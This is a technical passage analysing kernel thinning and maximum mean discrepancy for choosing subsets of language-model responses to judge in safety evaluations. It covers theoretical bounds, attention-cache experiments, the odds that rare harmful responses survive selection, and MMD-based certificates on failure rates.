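with probability at least 1 − δ/2 − δ′, where δ/2 is the chance that the method's own guarantee fails. As before, only the algorithm's choices are random. The theorem needs no assumption about the kernel or about where the data came from, and the embedding dimension does not appear. The proof splits the error into its part along the r leading eigenvectors, which the thinning method keeps small, and a remainder, which is small if λᵣ₊₁ is small.

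For a Gaussian kernel and data on a smooth surface of dimension d*, their second corollary replaces the embedding dimension with d*, but the bound on MMD² still contains (ln m)^(5d*/2). Responses to a single prompt might well lie near such a surface if most of them are variations on a few answers.

The constants make the bound weak at practical sizes. With ν = 0.0042, the value from the single-function theorem, the bound for 1,024 responses falls below uniform subsampling's largest possible mean squared MMD (about 1/1,024) only if r is at most six and λᵣ₊₁ is well below 1. A realistic response set is very unlikely to meet both conditions, because the eigenvalues add up to more than a million. The permitted rank grows almost in proportion to m, so the theorem becomes more useful for thinned sets of tens of thousands of responses.

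The same theorem contains a stronger result about similarities. For every response z in a chosen collection of N responses, the average similarity of z to the response set differs from its average similarity to the thinned set by at most ν · √(2 ln(2N/δ′)). In the running example, the difference is at most 0.026 for all 1,048,576 responses at once, whatever the embedding dimension.

### Lower bounds

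Dwivedi and Mackey compare their rates with two results on what any method can achieve. Phillips and Tai (2020) studied kernels that depend only on the distance between two points, under mild conditions that the Gaussian and Matérn kernels meet. They proved that every procedure that outputs √n points has, for some distribution, an MMD of at least the order of

min(√d · n^(−1/2), n^(−1/4)).

Tolstikhin and colleagues (2017) proved that the sample size limits how accurately any method can estimate a distribution in MMD. For any estimator that uses only n independent draws, there is a distribution from which its estimate differs by an MMD of at least order n^(−1/2), with probability at least one quarter. This holds for kernels such as the Gaussian and the Matérn, even when the estimate is not a subset of the draws.

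In low dimensions, kernel thinning is within logarithmic factors of the best possible result. The two terms of the Phillips and Tai bound are equal when d = √n, which is about 1,000 for a million responses. When text embeddings have at least that many dimensions, no method that keeps √n responses can guarantee a better order of error than uniform subsampling for every data set. Any such improvement in the MMD must come from structure in the particular data, such as rapidly falling eigenvalues. The dimension-free result for a single function is consistent with this, because the function with the largest error can differ between thinned sets.

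A better balancing algorithm would not help much either. Carrell and colleagues use the work of Phillips and Tai to show that no thinning method can have a ν of smaller order than 1/m. Kernel halving's ν exceeds this limit by a factor of the square root of a logarithm. Their Gram–Schmidt thinning reaches the limit, but takes on the order of n³ operations, or about 10¹⁸ for a million responses.

Weighting the kept responses after thinning also improves the result and takes less computation. Finding the weights that minimise the MMD takes on the order of n^(3/2) operations, or about a billion here. An average of judge labels can easily use these weights, but the limit of Tolstikhin and colleagues still applies to weighted sets.

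### Sampling error and thinning error

An evaluator ultimately cares about the model, and the response set is only a sample of what the model produces. By the triangle inequality,

MMD(model, thinned set) ≤ MMD(model, response set) + MMD(response set, thinned set).

Thinning controls only the second term. Sampling more responses reduces the first. If the responses are independent draws, the first term has a root-mean-square value of √((1 − average similarity)/n), which is at most 0.001 for a million responses.

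The first term also includes errors unrelated to sample size. If the prompts do not resemble those of real users, or the evaluator sampled at a different temperature from that used in deployment, the response set differs systematically from the behaviour of interest. A good thinned set reproduces that difference.

The split also helps with planning. Once the thinning error is well below the sampling error, further swaps or a better kernel-halving run will barely reduce the total error, and computing time is better used to generate more responses. If the thinning error dominates, which is more likely when a million responses are reduced to a thousand, keeping more of them helps.

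### Functions outside the RKHS

A judge's labels need not form a function in the RKHS. For this case Dwivedi and Mackey modify the split kernel by adding a second term, which equals 1 when x and y are the same entry in the list and 0 otherwise. Every function on the response set belongs to the RKHS of the enlarged kernel, since the added term supplies a separate spike for each response. Corollary 1 of *Generalized Kernel Thinning* then gives, for any function fixed in advance,

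error ≤ min(√m · max|f|, ‖f‖) · (1/m) · √(8 · ln(4/η) · ln(8tm/η)).

If f is outside the original RKHS, ‖f‖ counts as infinite and the first entry in the minimum applies. With m = √n, the bound is of order n^(−1/4) · √(ln n), slightly worse than for uniform subsampling. In the running example it equals 0.70 · max|f|, compared with 0.085 · max|f| for uniform subsampling. For a function with values between 0 and 1, an error bound of 0.70 is almost uninformative. The modification also weakens the bound for functions inside the RKHS, from 0.0125 · ‖f‖ to 0.022 · ‖f‖.

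To see why the rate is close to that of uniform subsampling, suppose the kernel consisted of the added term alone. Any two entries in the list would have similarity 0, so for every new pair the imbalance α would be 0 and the swap probability one half. Kernel halving would then be a form of random sampling. The original kernel helps only with functions that take similar values on similar responses, which an arbitrary bounded function need not do. Smoother functions outside the RKHS have error rates between these two cases.

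### Experiments on simulated data

Dwivedi and Mackey tested their methods on three groups of distributions, always thinning n points to √n and averaging the error over 10 runs. The first group contained mixtures of 4, 6 or 8 Gaussian clusters in the plane, and the second contained standard Gaussians in 2 to 100 dimensions. The third contained twelve Markov chain Monte Carlo settings from Bayesian inference for three differential-equation models: the Goodwin model of enzyme control and the Lotka–Volterra predator–prey model, each with 4 parameters, and the Hinch model of calcium signalling in heart cells, with 38.

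On the 8-cluster mixture, the MMD fell like n^(−1/2) for the Gaussian, B-spline and inverse multiquadric kernels and like n^(−0.36) for the Laplace kernel, as the theory predicts. With random sampling, it fell like n^(−1/4). The thinned points were also spread more evenly over the clusters, with fewer gaps and clumps. On the standard Gaussian, target KT had a clearly lower MMD than random sampling even in 100 dimensions, with as few as 4 points kept.

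The experiments also measured errors for individual functions. One, a randomly placed kernel bump, lies in the RKHS. The others lie outside it: the first coordinate, its square, and a standard benchmark for numerical integration, exp(−(1/d) · Σ|xⱼ − uⱼ|), with the uⱼ drawn at random from [0, 1]. On the standard Gaussian, target KT reduced the error for the bump, the first coordinate and the benchmark function, even with large d and small samples. For the differential-equation models, KT+ had a lower MMD than standard thinning, and a lower error on the individual functions in nearly every setting. The true averages are unknown for these models, so the experiments compared the thinned samples with the full chain, which measures only the error from thinning.

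These results show that the method can do much better than its worst-case bounds in high dimensions, but the conditions were favourable. The Gaussian tests used a bandwidth of √(2d), the typical distance between two points, so a typical pair had a similarity of about 0.61 in every dimension. Functions built from such a wide kernel vary slowly. The functions outside the RKHS were also continuous and fairly smooth, and none was the indicator of a small region.

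Random selection also did worse in two later applications. Carrell and colleagues used kernel halving with a linear kernel to choose the order in which a training algorithm visits its data. On a mortgage classification task, training converged much faster than with random reshuffling, and test accuracy matched that of the best greedy ordering. Chen and colleagues simulated systems of N interacting particles, letting each particle interact with only √N others. Choosing these by kernel thinning keeps the approximation error to order (ln N)²/N, while choosing them at random gives an error of at least order N^(−1/2). Kernel thinning also outperformed random choice in their experiments, which included training small neural networks. Mackey, who co-invented kernel thinning, co-wrote both papers.

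### Attention and cache compression in language models

Kernel thinning has a more direct use inside language models. In an attention layer, each token has a key vector and a value vector. To process a new token, the layer compares that token's query vector q with each key k and outputs an average of the values, weighted in proportion to exp(⟨q, k⟩/√d), where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. A subset of key–value pairs that preserves such averages can replace the full list, which is often long.

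Carrell and colleagues built Thinformer on this idea, using a kernel modelled on the terms of the attention average. They tested it on image models. In a vision transformer, replacing the two most computationally demanding attention layers with Thinformer lowered ImageNet accuracy from 82.55% to 82.18% and cut the running time of the first of these layers from 18.5 to 2.1 milliseconds. The four competing approximations were all slower and less accurate, with accuracies from 80.56% to 82.05%.

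Gong and colleagues extended the method to language models with their streaming version. At a context of 512,000 tokens, it computed attention 61 times faster than FlashAttention 2, a highly optimised exact implementation. Replacing exact attention in every layer of the ChatGLM2-6B-32K model raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by at most 6%. On competition mathematics, besides saving memory, a suitable setting retained 99% of the accuracy with 55% of the computing time. Their method did better than five established ways of shrinking the cache, but uniform subsampling was not among them, so the mathematics results do not show how much the kernel contributes.

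Cohen (2026) made that comparison independently of the inventors in *Query-Oblivious Coresets for Softmax Attention*. The test used key–value caches from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with nine attention heads per model and six prompts per head. Cohen excluded cases where a handful of keys received nearly all the attention, leaving 28 cases for Qwen and 27 for Llama. The table gives the median, over cases and random seeds, of the largest error on the model's own queries, relative to the length of the longest value vector. The "oracle" is a reference method that is given the queries in advance and keeps the keys with the most attention.

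| Model and method | 1/64 of pairs kept | 1/16 kept | 1/4 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, uniform subsampling | 0.550 | 0.490 | 0.291 |
| Qwen, kernel halving | 0.578 | 0.454 | 0.291 |
| Qwen, oracle | 0.362 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Llama, uniform subsampling | 0.382 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Llama, kernel halving | 0.397 | 0.305 | 0.199 |
| Llama, oracle | 0.174 | 0.104 | 0.047 |

In Cohen's test on real model caches, kernel halving and uniform subsampling performed almost equally well. Cohen used a reimplementation without the refinement step and measured the worst error in single heads rather than the accuracy of final answers, so the result does not contradict that of Gong and colleagues. It shows that balancing under a kernel sometimes brings no visible benefit on real model data. Cohen's own construction, which replaces the balancing step with one that takes more computation, also tied with uniform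 subsampling on these caches. On synthetic data with much smaller vectors, it needed 3.2 to 5.3 times fewer pairs.

The theory helps explain the tie. *Nearly Optimal Attention Coresets* (2026) proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds on how many pairs must remain for a compressed cache to answer every query of bounded length. Guarantees of this kind contain a factor e^ρ, where ρ is the length of the longest query times the largest distance of a key from the average key. Cohen measured ρ in every head of the two models and found medians of 54 and 41 and no value below 24, so the guarantees would require more pairs than the cache contains. When ρ is this large, the kernel similarity between two keys is close to zero unless they belong to the same tight cluster. Kernel halving then has very little to balance, so most of its choices are close to fair coin flips.

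## Do rare failures survive in the thinned set?

Suppose the careful judge would label 105 of the 1,048,576 responses harmful, a failure rate of about one in 10,000. At that rate, the thinned set of 1,024 responses would contain about 0.1 failures. Since it can only contain a whole number of failures, its failure rate must be either zero or at least about ten times the original rate. It will be zero in most runs, because the chance that a subset produced by KT-SPLIT contains any failure is at most 10.3%, whichever kernel the evaluator chooses. For uniform subsampling, the chance is 9.75%.

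### What leaving out every failure does to the MMD

Let G be the distribution of the harmless responses in the response set and H that of the harmful ones. The response set is then a mixture of the two, with weight 1 − p on G and weight p on H. Take a subset of m responses that contains j failures, and suppose that its harmless responses have the same average bump as G and its failures the same average bump as H. The subset is the same mixture with j/m in place of p. Subtracting one average bump from the other leaves only the difference in weights:

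MMD(response set, subset) = |j/m − p| · MMD(G, H).

The four-response example from the first section satisfies the condition exactly, because its thinned set kept all three refusals. In that example, p is 1/4, j is 0 and MMD(G, H) is 1.211, which gives 0.303, as before.

In the running example, a subset with no failures has an MMD of 0.0001 · MMD(G, H). With one failure the MMD is 0.00088 · MMD(G, H), almost nine times as large. The number of failures j that minimises MMD is the whole number nearest to mp, so when p is below 1/(2m), or one in 2,048 in this example, the subset with the lowest MMD contains no failures. A better optimiser would not help an evaluator here, because discarding all 105 failures gives the lowest possible MMD.

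*FAST* (2025), which develops a different way of choosing coresets, proves that for any bounded kernel there are distributions whose MMD to a target shrinks to zero while their third or higher moments do not approach the target's. A small mixture weight is enough, because moving a share ε of the probability to a point at distance D changes the MMD by at most √2 · ε with the kernels used here, however large D is, but changes the r-th moment by roughly ε · Dʳ. The harm indicator never exceeds 1, so it cannot diverge in this way, but a group with a tiny weight still has a tiny effect on the MMD, however much it matters to the evaluator.

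### When the best subset does keep a failure

The identity assumes that the subset can match the harmless responses perfectly, and 1,024 responses rarely can. A simple model shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the response set consists of groups of near-copies, with similarity 1 within a group and 0 between groups. If group c makes up a share q_c of the response set and the subset contains n_c of its members, then

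MMD² = sum over groups of (n_c/m − q_c)².

Minimising this is equivalent to allocating m parliamentary seats by the largest-remainder method. Each group has a quota of m · q_c seats and first receives the whole-number part. The remaining seats go to the groups with the largest fractional parts. If all harmless responses form one group, its quota is 1,023.9 and the failures' quota is 0.1, so the harmless group gets every seat.

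Now suppose 90% of the responses are near-identical refusals, the 105 failures are near-copies of each other, and the remaining 104,753 responses resemble nothing else. The refusals have a quota of 921.6 and get 922 seats. The failures get the next seat because their quota of 0.103, though small, is larger than the 0.001 quota of each one-of-a-kind response. The remaining 101 seats go to one-of-a-kind responses. The best subset therefore contains exactly one failure, even though p is far below 1/(2m).

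The preference is very weak. This subset has an MMD of 0.00986, and replacing its failure with a one-of-a-kind response raises the MMD to only 0.00987. The result also depends on the failures being near-copies of each other. If all 105 are different, each has the same tiny quota as any other unusual response, and the MMD gives no reason to favour the failures. Harmful answers to a single prompt might share enough wording to form a group, but harmful answers across a whole benchmark probably would not.

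### The chance that halving selects a failure

KT-SPLIT does not search for the best subset, so its behaviour needs a separate argument. Kernel halving swaps a pair with probability ½(1 − α/a), cut off at 0 and 1. If every earlier assignment were reversed, the imbalance function ψ and α would both change sign, but the threshold a would stay the same because it depends only on the pairs. A swap probability of 0.614 would become 0.386. Any sequence of assignments therefore has the same probability as its mirror image, in which every point goes to the other half.

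Each response therefore lands in the first half with probability exactly one half. This holds for any kernel, any embedding and any order of the list that does not depend on the coin flips. The same argument applies to each later halving, given the outcome of the earlier ones. After ten halvings, each response is in any particular candidate subset with probability 1/1,024, which is m/n, the same as under uniform subsampling. Compress++ also consists of halvings, so the probability is again m/n as long as no swapping step follows.

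KT-SPLIT divides the response set into 1,024 candidates. The 105 failures can be in at most 105 of them, so at least 919 candidates contain none. The expected number of failures in a candidate is 105/1,024, or about 0.10, and the probability that a candidate contains at least one failure cannot exceed that number.

The kernel can affect only how the failures are spread across subsets. Under uniform subsampling, some subsets contain two or more failures, which leaves slightly more subsets with none. A kernel that assigns high similarity to the failures can spread them more evenly, particularly if the evaluator has sorted the list to place them next to each other, because halving always puts the two members of a pair in different halves. At this size, perfect spreading would raise the chance of catching at least one failure from 9.75% to 10.25%. The advantage grows as the evaluator keeps more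 responses.

| Responses kept | Expected failures | Chance of at least one, uniform subsampling | Highest possible chance, KT-SPLIT with any kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.10 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 4,096 | 0.41 | 33.7% | 41.0% |
| 8,192 | 0.82 | 56.1% | 82.0% |
| 16,384 | 1.64 | 80.9% | 100% |
| 32,768 | 3.28 | 96.4% | 100% |

The last column is an upper bound, and a kernel that places failures among similar-looking harmless responses will fall far short of it. In the most favourable case, kernel thinning needs about 9,500 responses for a 95% chance of including a failure, about a third of the 29,500 that uniform subsampling needs. At one minute each, a person would still take about 158 hours to judge 9,500 responses. Chen and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms: a larger coreset has a smaller error but requires more work each time it is used.

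These figures do not depend on how the failures are distributed over prompts. Each failure has the same 1-in-1,024 chance of selection whether the failures are spread over a hundred prompts or all come from one prompt that always gets a harmful answer.

### What KT-SWAP changes

The symmetry argument applies to a candidate fixed in advance, but KT-SWAP picks the candidate with the lowest MMD, which may depend on whether the candidate contains a failure. The effect should be small. Replacing one harmless response with a failure in an otherwise typical subset changes the squared MMD by an amount on the order of 1/m², or about one millionth, whereas a uniform subsample has an average squared MMD of nearly 500 millionths if the average similarity in the response set is one half. The other 1,023 responses will nearly always determine which candidate is picked, so the chosen candidate should contain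 a failure about one time in ten.

The exchanges that follow can matter more. The definition of the MMD implies that, at each position, KT-SWAP installs the response z with the largest value of

(average similarity of z to the response set) − (1/m) · (sum of the similarities of z to the other m − 1 kept responses).

This quantity is large when the thinned set under-represents the region around z. In the model with groups of near-copies, it equals the group's share of the response set minus its current share of the thinned set. We can therefore use it to follow the exchanges in the two cases above.

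Suppose all harmless responses form one group and KT-SWAP is reviewing the position that holds the thinned set's only failure. With that response removed, the harmless group is 0.9 of a seat short and the failures are 0.1 short, so KT-SWAP puts a harmless response there. It does the same at every position where it finds a failure, so the final set contains none, even though KT-SPLIT had a 10% chance of including one.

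In the case with 90% refusals and many one-of-a-kind responses, every run instead ends with exactly one failure, which a judge reading the thinned set would find. Once the refusals have their 922 places, the failures are the most under-represented group, and KT-SWAP replaces a one-of-a-kind response with a failure. If it later revisits that position, it puts a failure there again. But an evaluator who estimated the failure rate from this set would get one in 1,024, about ten times the true value.

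Real response sets lie between these cases, and without testing the data at hand, an evaluator can't tell whether the exchanges will make rare failures more or less likely to be kept. An evaluator who wants to know the selection probability exactly should stop after KT-SPLIT and use a candidate coreset fixed in advance.

### The guarantees applied to the harm indicator

The theorems from the previous section are too weak to be informative at this failure rate. If we allow a 10% chance that the bound fails, instead of 5%, Dwivedi and Mackey's single-function bound limits the error to 0.0112 times the function's RKHS norm. For a harm indicator of norm 1, the share of failures in the thinned set is then within 0.0112 of the true rate. The true rate is 0.0001, so any number of failures from 0 to 11 satisfies the bound.

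If the harm indicator lies outside the RKHS, only their result for arbitrary bounded functions applies, and it requires the modified split kernel. At the same confidence, its bound is 0.63, which a thinned set with 600 failures would satisfy.

Estimating the error of uniform subsampling doesn't require a theorem about kernels. The standard error of the estimated failure rate is about √(p/m), or 0.0003 in the example. The typical error is therefore three times the rate itself, so the estimate is poor, but the error is still far below 0.0112.

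Bounds of this kind describe the worst case, and actual errors can be much smaller. Because halving is symmetric, the average number of failures in a KT-SPLIT candidate over runs equals its proportional share. The count in any one run is a whole number, so if the average is 0.1025, the count must be 0 in most runs and 1 or more in some. The variance of this count is at least r(1 − r), where r is the fractional part of the average. The smallest typical error that any kernel can achieve with one candidate is therefore √(r(1 − r))/m.

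| Failure rate | Expected failures among 1,024 | Standard error, uniform subsampling | Smallest possible standard error, KT-SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.00031 | 0.00030 |
| 0.1% | 1.02 | 0.00099 | 0.00015 |
| 1% | 10.2 | 0.0031 | 0.0004 |
| 10% | 102.4 | 0.0094 | 0.0005 |

At a failure rate of one in 10,000, even an ideal kernel would reduce the error by only 5%. Most of the error arises because each response must be kept or dropped whole, and no choice of embedding or bandwidth changes that. An evaluator can avoid this error by weighting the kept responses unequally or by running a lightweight judge before selection, but those are different methods. At rates of 1% and above, kernel thinning could reduce the error much more, depending on how well the kernel places harmful responses close to each other and away from harmless ones.

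### The failure rate at which thinning starts to help

One can also ask when the guarantee itself becomes better than what uniform subsampling offers. When the thinned set contains enough failures for the normal approximation to hold, 90% of uniform subsamples have an error below 1.645 · √(p(1 − p)/m). Setting this equal to 0.0112 · ‖f‖ gives the break-even condition

p(1 − p) = 0.0473 · ‖f‖².

For norm 1 the solution is a failure rate of 5.0%. Below that rate, uniform subsampling gives the stronger assurance.

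The norm in this formula can be slightly lower than that of the harm indicator. Adding a constant to a function changes its average over the response set and over the thinned set equally, so the error stays the same. The formula can therefore use the smallest norm of any function in the RKHS that is exactly 1 higher on every harmful response than on every harmless one. This norm is at least 0.71 for any kernel that is never negative, by the inequality in the first section that limits how much a function can differ between two responses.

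| Norm | Failure rate above which the kernel thinning guarantee is stronger |
|---|---|
| 0.71 (lowest possible) | 2.4% |
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 1.5 | 12% |
| 2 | 25% |
| above 2.3 | none |

The last row follows because p(1 − p) is at most one quarter. By the same inequality, the norm exceeds 2.3 if any harmful response has a similarity of at least 0.91 to a harmless one. A set of a million responses seems likely to contain such a pair.

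Keeping more responses lowers the break-even rate, but at norm 1 the thinned set still needs to contain roughly 50 failures before the single-function guarantee is stronger than that of uniform subsampling. Even if the evaluator kept half of the entire response set, the break-even rate would be about one in 4,200, partly because a uniform subsample of that size is already very accurate. So for failures at one in 10,000, the guarantee at norm 1 is weaker than that of uniform subsampling at every size the algorithm can produce.

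The comparison can favour kernel thinning for common failures. Broadwater and Broadwater measured a pooled rate of 7.5% unsafe responses for Qwen 2.5 7B, which is above the break-even rate at norm 1. With 1,024 responses kept, uniform subsampling would estimate that rate to within 0.0135 in 90% of cases, and the kernel thinning guarantee is 0.0112. They measured a rate of 0.63% for Gemma 3n E4B, which is well below break-even. Uniform subsampling would estimate that rate to within 0.0041 in 90% of cases, while the kernel thinning guarantee is still 0.0112.

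Kernel thinning is better suited to average scores than to rare events. A rating of tone, helpfulness or severity on a scale of 0 to 1 tends to change gradually between similar responses, and most responses contribute to its average. Such functions can have a norm that is small compared with their standard deviation, which makes the guarantee useful. Measured errors are often smaller than the guarantee requires. In Dwivedi and Mackey's original experiments on Gaussian data, which thinned sets of n points (up to 65,536) to √n points, the MMD fell like n^(−0.42) in 10 dimensions and n^(−0.33) in 100, compared with n^(−0.25) for random sampling. If the 100-dimensional trend continued to a million points and both methods began from a similar level, kernel thinning would have about a third of the MMD of random sampling.

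Uniform subsampling would need about nine times as many responses to reduce its own MMD to a third. This matters when judging each response takes a long time. Suppose a panel of experts spends half an hour on each response to rate how much practical help it would give an attacker. Rating 1,024 responses takes 512 hours, and rating nine times as many takes about 4,600. The few hours of computation needed for thinning are negligible by comparison. The saving on text could be much smaller, since embedded responses are not Gaussian and the test on attention caches described in the previous section showed no gain over uniform subsampling.

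### What researchers have tested so far

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used kernel thinning, or any other method that minimises the MMD, to select model responses for a safety evaluation. The applications by Carrell and colleagues and Gong and colleagues serve other purposes, such as faster attention and smaller caches. The probabilities above follow from the algorithm, and no experiment on harmful responses has yet confirmed them.

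Most research on making evaluations more efficient is about selecting prompts. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of benchmark compression, describes methods that run a model on a fixed part of a benchmark to estimate its score or rank on the whole. Some choose items by their text or the skills they require, others use the results of previously tested models, and a third group uses a signal from the model under test that takes little compute to obtain. None of them takes a large set of already sampled responses and chooses which ones a judge should read.

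In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026), three methods that select diverse prompts reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of models with a rank correlation of about 0.98, averaged over four benchmarks, under mild compression. A subset can preserve the ranking and still lose the rare cases, because removing a few unusual items hardly changes models' overall scores.

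The closest available evidence to a direct comparison is in *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), a study of automated attacks on language models. It compared ten methods, including random sampling and kernel herding, for choosing 50 harmful behaviours from 278 in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. The study used greedy facility location, which tries to maximise the total similarity between each behaviour and its nearest selected neighbour. This was the only method that combined near-optimal average coverage with the best worst-case coverage. The result shows that researchers who wanted no category of harm to be poorly represented preferred an objective other than the MMD. Because they judged the methods on coverage, it doesn't show that herding failed to minimise the MMD.

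*Metric Match* (2026) selects a limited number of items for expensive human rating, to check how well an automated judge agrees with people. It uses other models as stand-ins for the people and, from many candidate subsets, picks the one on which the judge's agreement with the stand-ins is closest to its agreement with them on the full collection. The method aims to preserve a single overall statistic, the kind of quantity that a small subset can preserve well.

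Testing directly whether rare failures survive kernel thinning would not be difficult. Angell and colleagues labelled more than fifteen million sampled responses, and anyone with a similar collection could thin it repeatedly and count the failures that remain. The average count for KT-SPLIT alone is known in advance, so the experiment would be most informative about KT-SWAP, whose exchanges may remove the last failure or add one depending on how the embedding groups the responses.

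## Does a small maximum mean discrepancy limit the rate of harmful behaviour?

A judge who reads all 1,024 responses in the thinned set will usually find no failure if the model fails once in 10,000 responses. The evaluator also knows the exact MMD between the thinned set and the response set. This implies an upper limit on the failure rate among the unread responses, but the limit is far too high to be useful when failures are rare.

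### An upper limit on the failure rate

The harm indicator may lie outside the RKHS, where the MMD gives no bound. An evaluator can get around this with a function g that lies inside the RKHS and never falls below the harm indicator, so that g is at least 1 on every harmful response and at least 0 on every other. The average of g is then at least as high as the failure rate, and its averages over two sets differ by at most ‖g‖ times the MMD between them. Therefore

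p ≤ (average of g over the thinned set) + ‖g‖ · MMD.

If the MMD is measured between the thinned set and the response set, p is the share of failures in the response set. If it is measured between the thinned set and the model's output distribution, p is the model's failure rate. We call such an upper limit on p a certificate.

The idea comes from optimisation and control. Engineers there often have to keep the probability of a bad event below a set level (a "chance constraint") while knowing the distribution of events only from a sample. A cautious engineer requires the constraint to hold for every distribution within some distance of the sample, and calls this collection of distributions an ambiguity set. *Distributionally Robust Optimal and Safe Control of Stochastic Systems* (2023) is one of several works that measure the distance by the MMD. Nemmour, Kremer and colleagues (2022), in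 *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distributionally Robust Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Optimization with Finite-Sample Guarantee*, give a formula for the highest probability that a bad event can have within such a set. In the terms used here it is

highest possible failure rate = minimum over g₀ and g of [g₀ + (average of g over the sample) + ε · ‖g‖],

where ε is the largest MMD allowed, and g₀ + g must be at least 1 on harmful responses and at least 0 on all others. The constant g₀ adds nothing to the norm, so including it can lower the limit. Because the formula is an equality, nobody can derive a better limit from the sample and the MMD alone.

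In the four-response example from the first section, dropping the harmful response d gave an MMD of 0.303. The best choice of g₀ + g is 0 on the refusals and 1 on d, and the norm of g is then 0.826. The limit is 0.826 × 0.303 = 0.25, which is the true failure rate and so the lowest valid limit. If d has similarity 0.7 to the refusals, the MMD drops to 0.171 but the norm rises to 1.46, so the limit is still 0.25.

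The limit is exact in both cases because the missing failure accounts for the entire MMD. In a realistic thinned set, nearly all of the MMD comes from small mismatches among harmless responses. The evaluator can't tell how much, if any, comes from missing failures, so they have to allow that all of it might.

### Why the limit cannot fall below about one in a thousand

When k(x, x) = 1, a function's value at any response is at most its norm. A function g that reaches 1 on a harmful response therefore has a norm of at least 1, so without the constant g₀ the certificate is never lower than the MMD.

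An MMD of at most ε cannot certify a failure rate much below ε. Suppose we move a share w of the thinned set's total weight onto a single harmful response x. The MMD between the new distribution and the thinned set is w · D, where D is the MMD between x alone and the thinned set. A distribution with failure rate ε/D is therefore within ε of the thinned set, and a valid certificate has to allow for it. D is at most √2 if the kernel is never negative, so the certified limit on the failure rate is always at least ε/√2, or about 0.71 · ε.

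How small can ε be? Even an evaluator who keeps every response still has the sampling error, which is typically up to 1/√n, or about one in 1,000 in the running example. A certificate needs a value that the error rarely exceeds, and Nemmour and colleagues use the bound

MMD(model, response set) ≤ 1/√n + √(2 · ln(1/δ) / n),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ when k(x, x) = 1. At 95% confidence it comes to 0.0034, or about one in 300.

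They consider this bound too cautious and propose a bootstrap instead. A program draws many new samples of size n from the original sample, with replacement, and records the MMD between each one and the original. In their example with 100 points from a normal distribution, the 95th percentile of the squared MMD was 0.013, which gives an MMD of 0.114, compared with 0.345 from the formula. If the same ratio held for a million responses, the bootstrap would lower the certificate from one in 300 to about one in 900. The bootstrap is only approximately valid for finite samples, and the limit still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

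Judging the responses gives a much lower limit. If a judge labels all n = 1,048,576 responses and finds no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 3 in a million. The table also includes thinned sets of 1,024 responses. Its figures assume that the average similarity in the response set is one half and that kernel thinning gives a third of the MMD that uniform subsampling does, as the experiments on Gaussian data suggest it might.

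| Method | 95% upper limit on the model's failure rate |
|---|---|
| Judge all 1,048,576 responses, no failure found | 0.0003% |
| Judge 1,024 responses chosen uniformly, no failure found | 0.29% |
| Certificate at norm 1, all responses kept | 0.34% |
| Certificate at norm 1, 1,024 responses from kernel thinning | 1.1% |
| Certificate at norm 1, 1,024 responses chosen uniformly | 2.6% |

As the second row shows, a person who reads about a thousand randomly chosen responses and finds nothing harmful gets a smaller upper limit on the harmful rate than the certificate would give with a million responses and no thinning error. To certify a failure rate below one in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 1.2 billion responses using the certificate at norm 1, but only 30,000 if a judge checks them all and finds no failures.

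### The difficulty of finding a suitable function

The certificates in the table are optimistic because they assume a function g with norm 1 that averages zero over the thinned set. Without a constant, the only function of norm 1 that reaches 1 on a harmful response x is a single bump centred on x. Its average over the thinned set is the average similarity of x to the kept responses. If this is 0.2, the limit on the failure rate is above 20%. Subtracting a constant can fix this when all harmless responses are about equally similar to x, as in the four-response example, but in a varied response set they won't be.

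A narrower kernel lowers the average similarity but can increase the norm of g. If the model can fail in r ways that have zero similarity under the kernel, g must have a separate bump for each, and its norm is at least √r. With 25 such kinds of failure, the norm is at least 5, and the 0.34% in the table becomes at least 1.7%. The constant does not help much here if the harmless responses are also varied.

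The function g must be at least 1 on every harmful response the model could produce, including failures nobody has seen. Nemmour and colleagues note that the exact problem is intractable, so their algorithm checks the condition only at the sampled points, which they prove adds an error of order 1/√N for N points. In a safety evaluation where the judge finds no failure, g = 0 would pass every check, and the formula would return a failure rate of zero.

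*Worst-Case Risk Quantification under Distributional Ambiguity* (Zhu, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2020) describes the zero-count problem, in which the ordinary estimate of a risk is zero because the sample contains no bad outcomes, however serious the rare outcomes may be. In the paper's method, the user adds candidate outcomes, including some bad ones. A program then looks for the weights on all the outcomes that make a bad one as likely as possible without exceeding the allowed MMD. For a language model, the candidates could be harmful responses sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model.

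The computed worst case approaches the true one from below as the user adds candidates. It can therefore show that a certain failure rate is compatible with the data, but it can't rule out higher rates. Even in a test with a single real-valued variable, the computed worst case exceeded the limit from Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the mean and variance, once the allowed MMD was large enough.

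### Where a certificate is still useful

A limit of one or a few percent can be good enough when the tolerated failure rate is high. In a simulated investment problem, Nemmour and colleagues found that decisions based on the sample alone broke the risk limit at every sample size tested, while decisions that included an MMD margin met it from 100 samples upwards. An evaluator who asks whether a chatbot's tone is unsuitable in more than 5% of conversations is in a similar position.

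The certificate also applies to distributions that nobody has judged, which is its main advantage over the 3/n limit. Suppose a judge labelled responses to last month's prompts, and the evaluator now has a large set of unjudged responses to this month's. The 3/n limit holds only for last month's prompts. But the evaluator can compute the MMD between the two sets, and if it is 0.02 and g has norm 1.5, the failure rate in the new set is at most the average of g over the old set plus 3 percentage points. An evaluator could use this bound to find out that the old labels are no longer enough, before anyone judges a new response. The bound requires g to be valid for the new responses too, which is a strong assumption if the new prompts lead to new kinds of failure.

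### Kernels that separate all distributions

A small MMD doesn't guarantee that two distributions agree on rare failures, even if the kernel is characteristic, meaning that the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic at every bandwidth.

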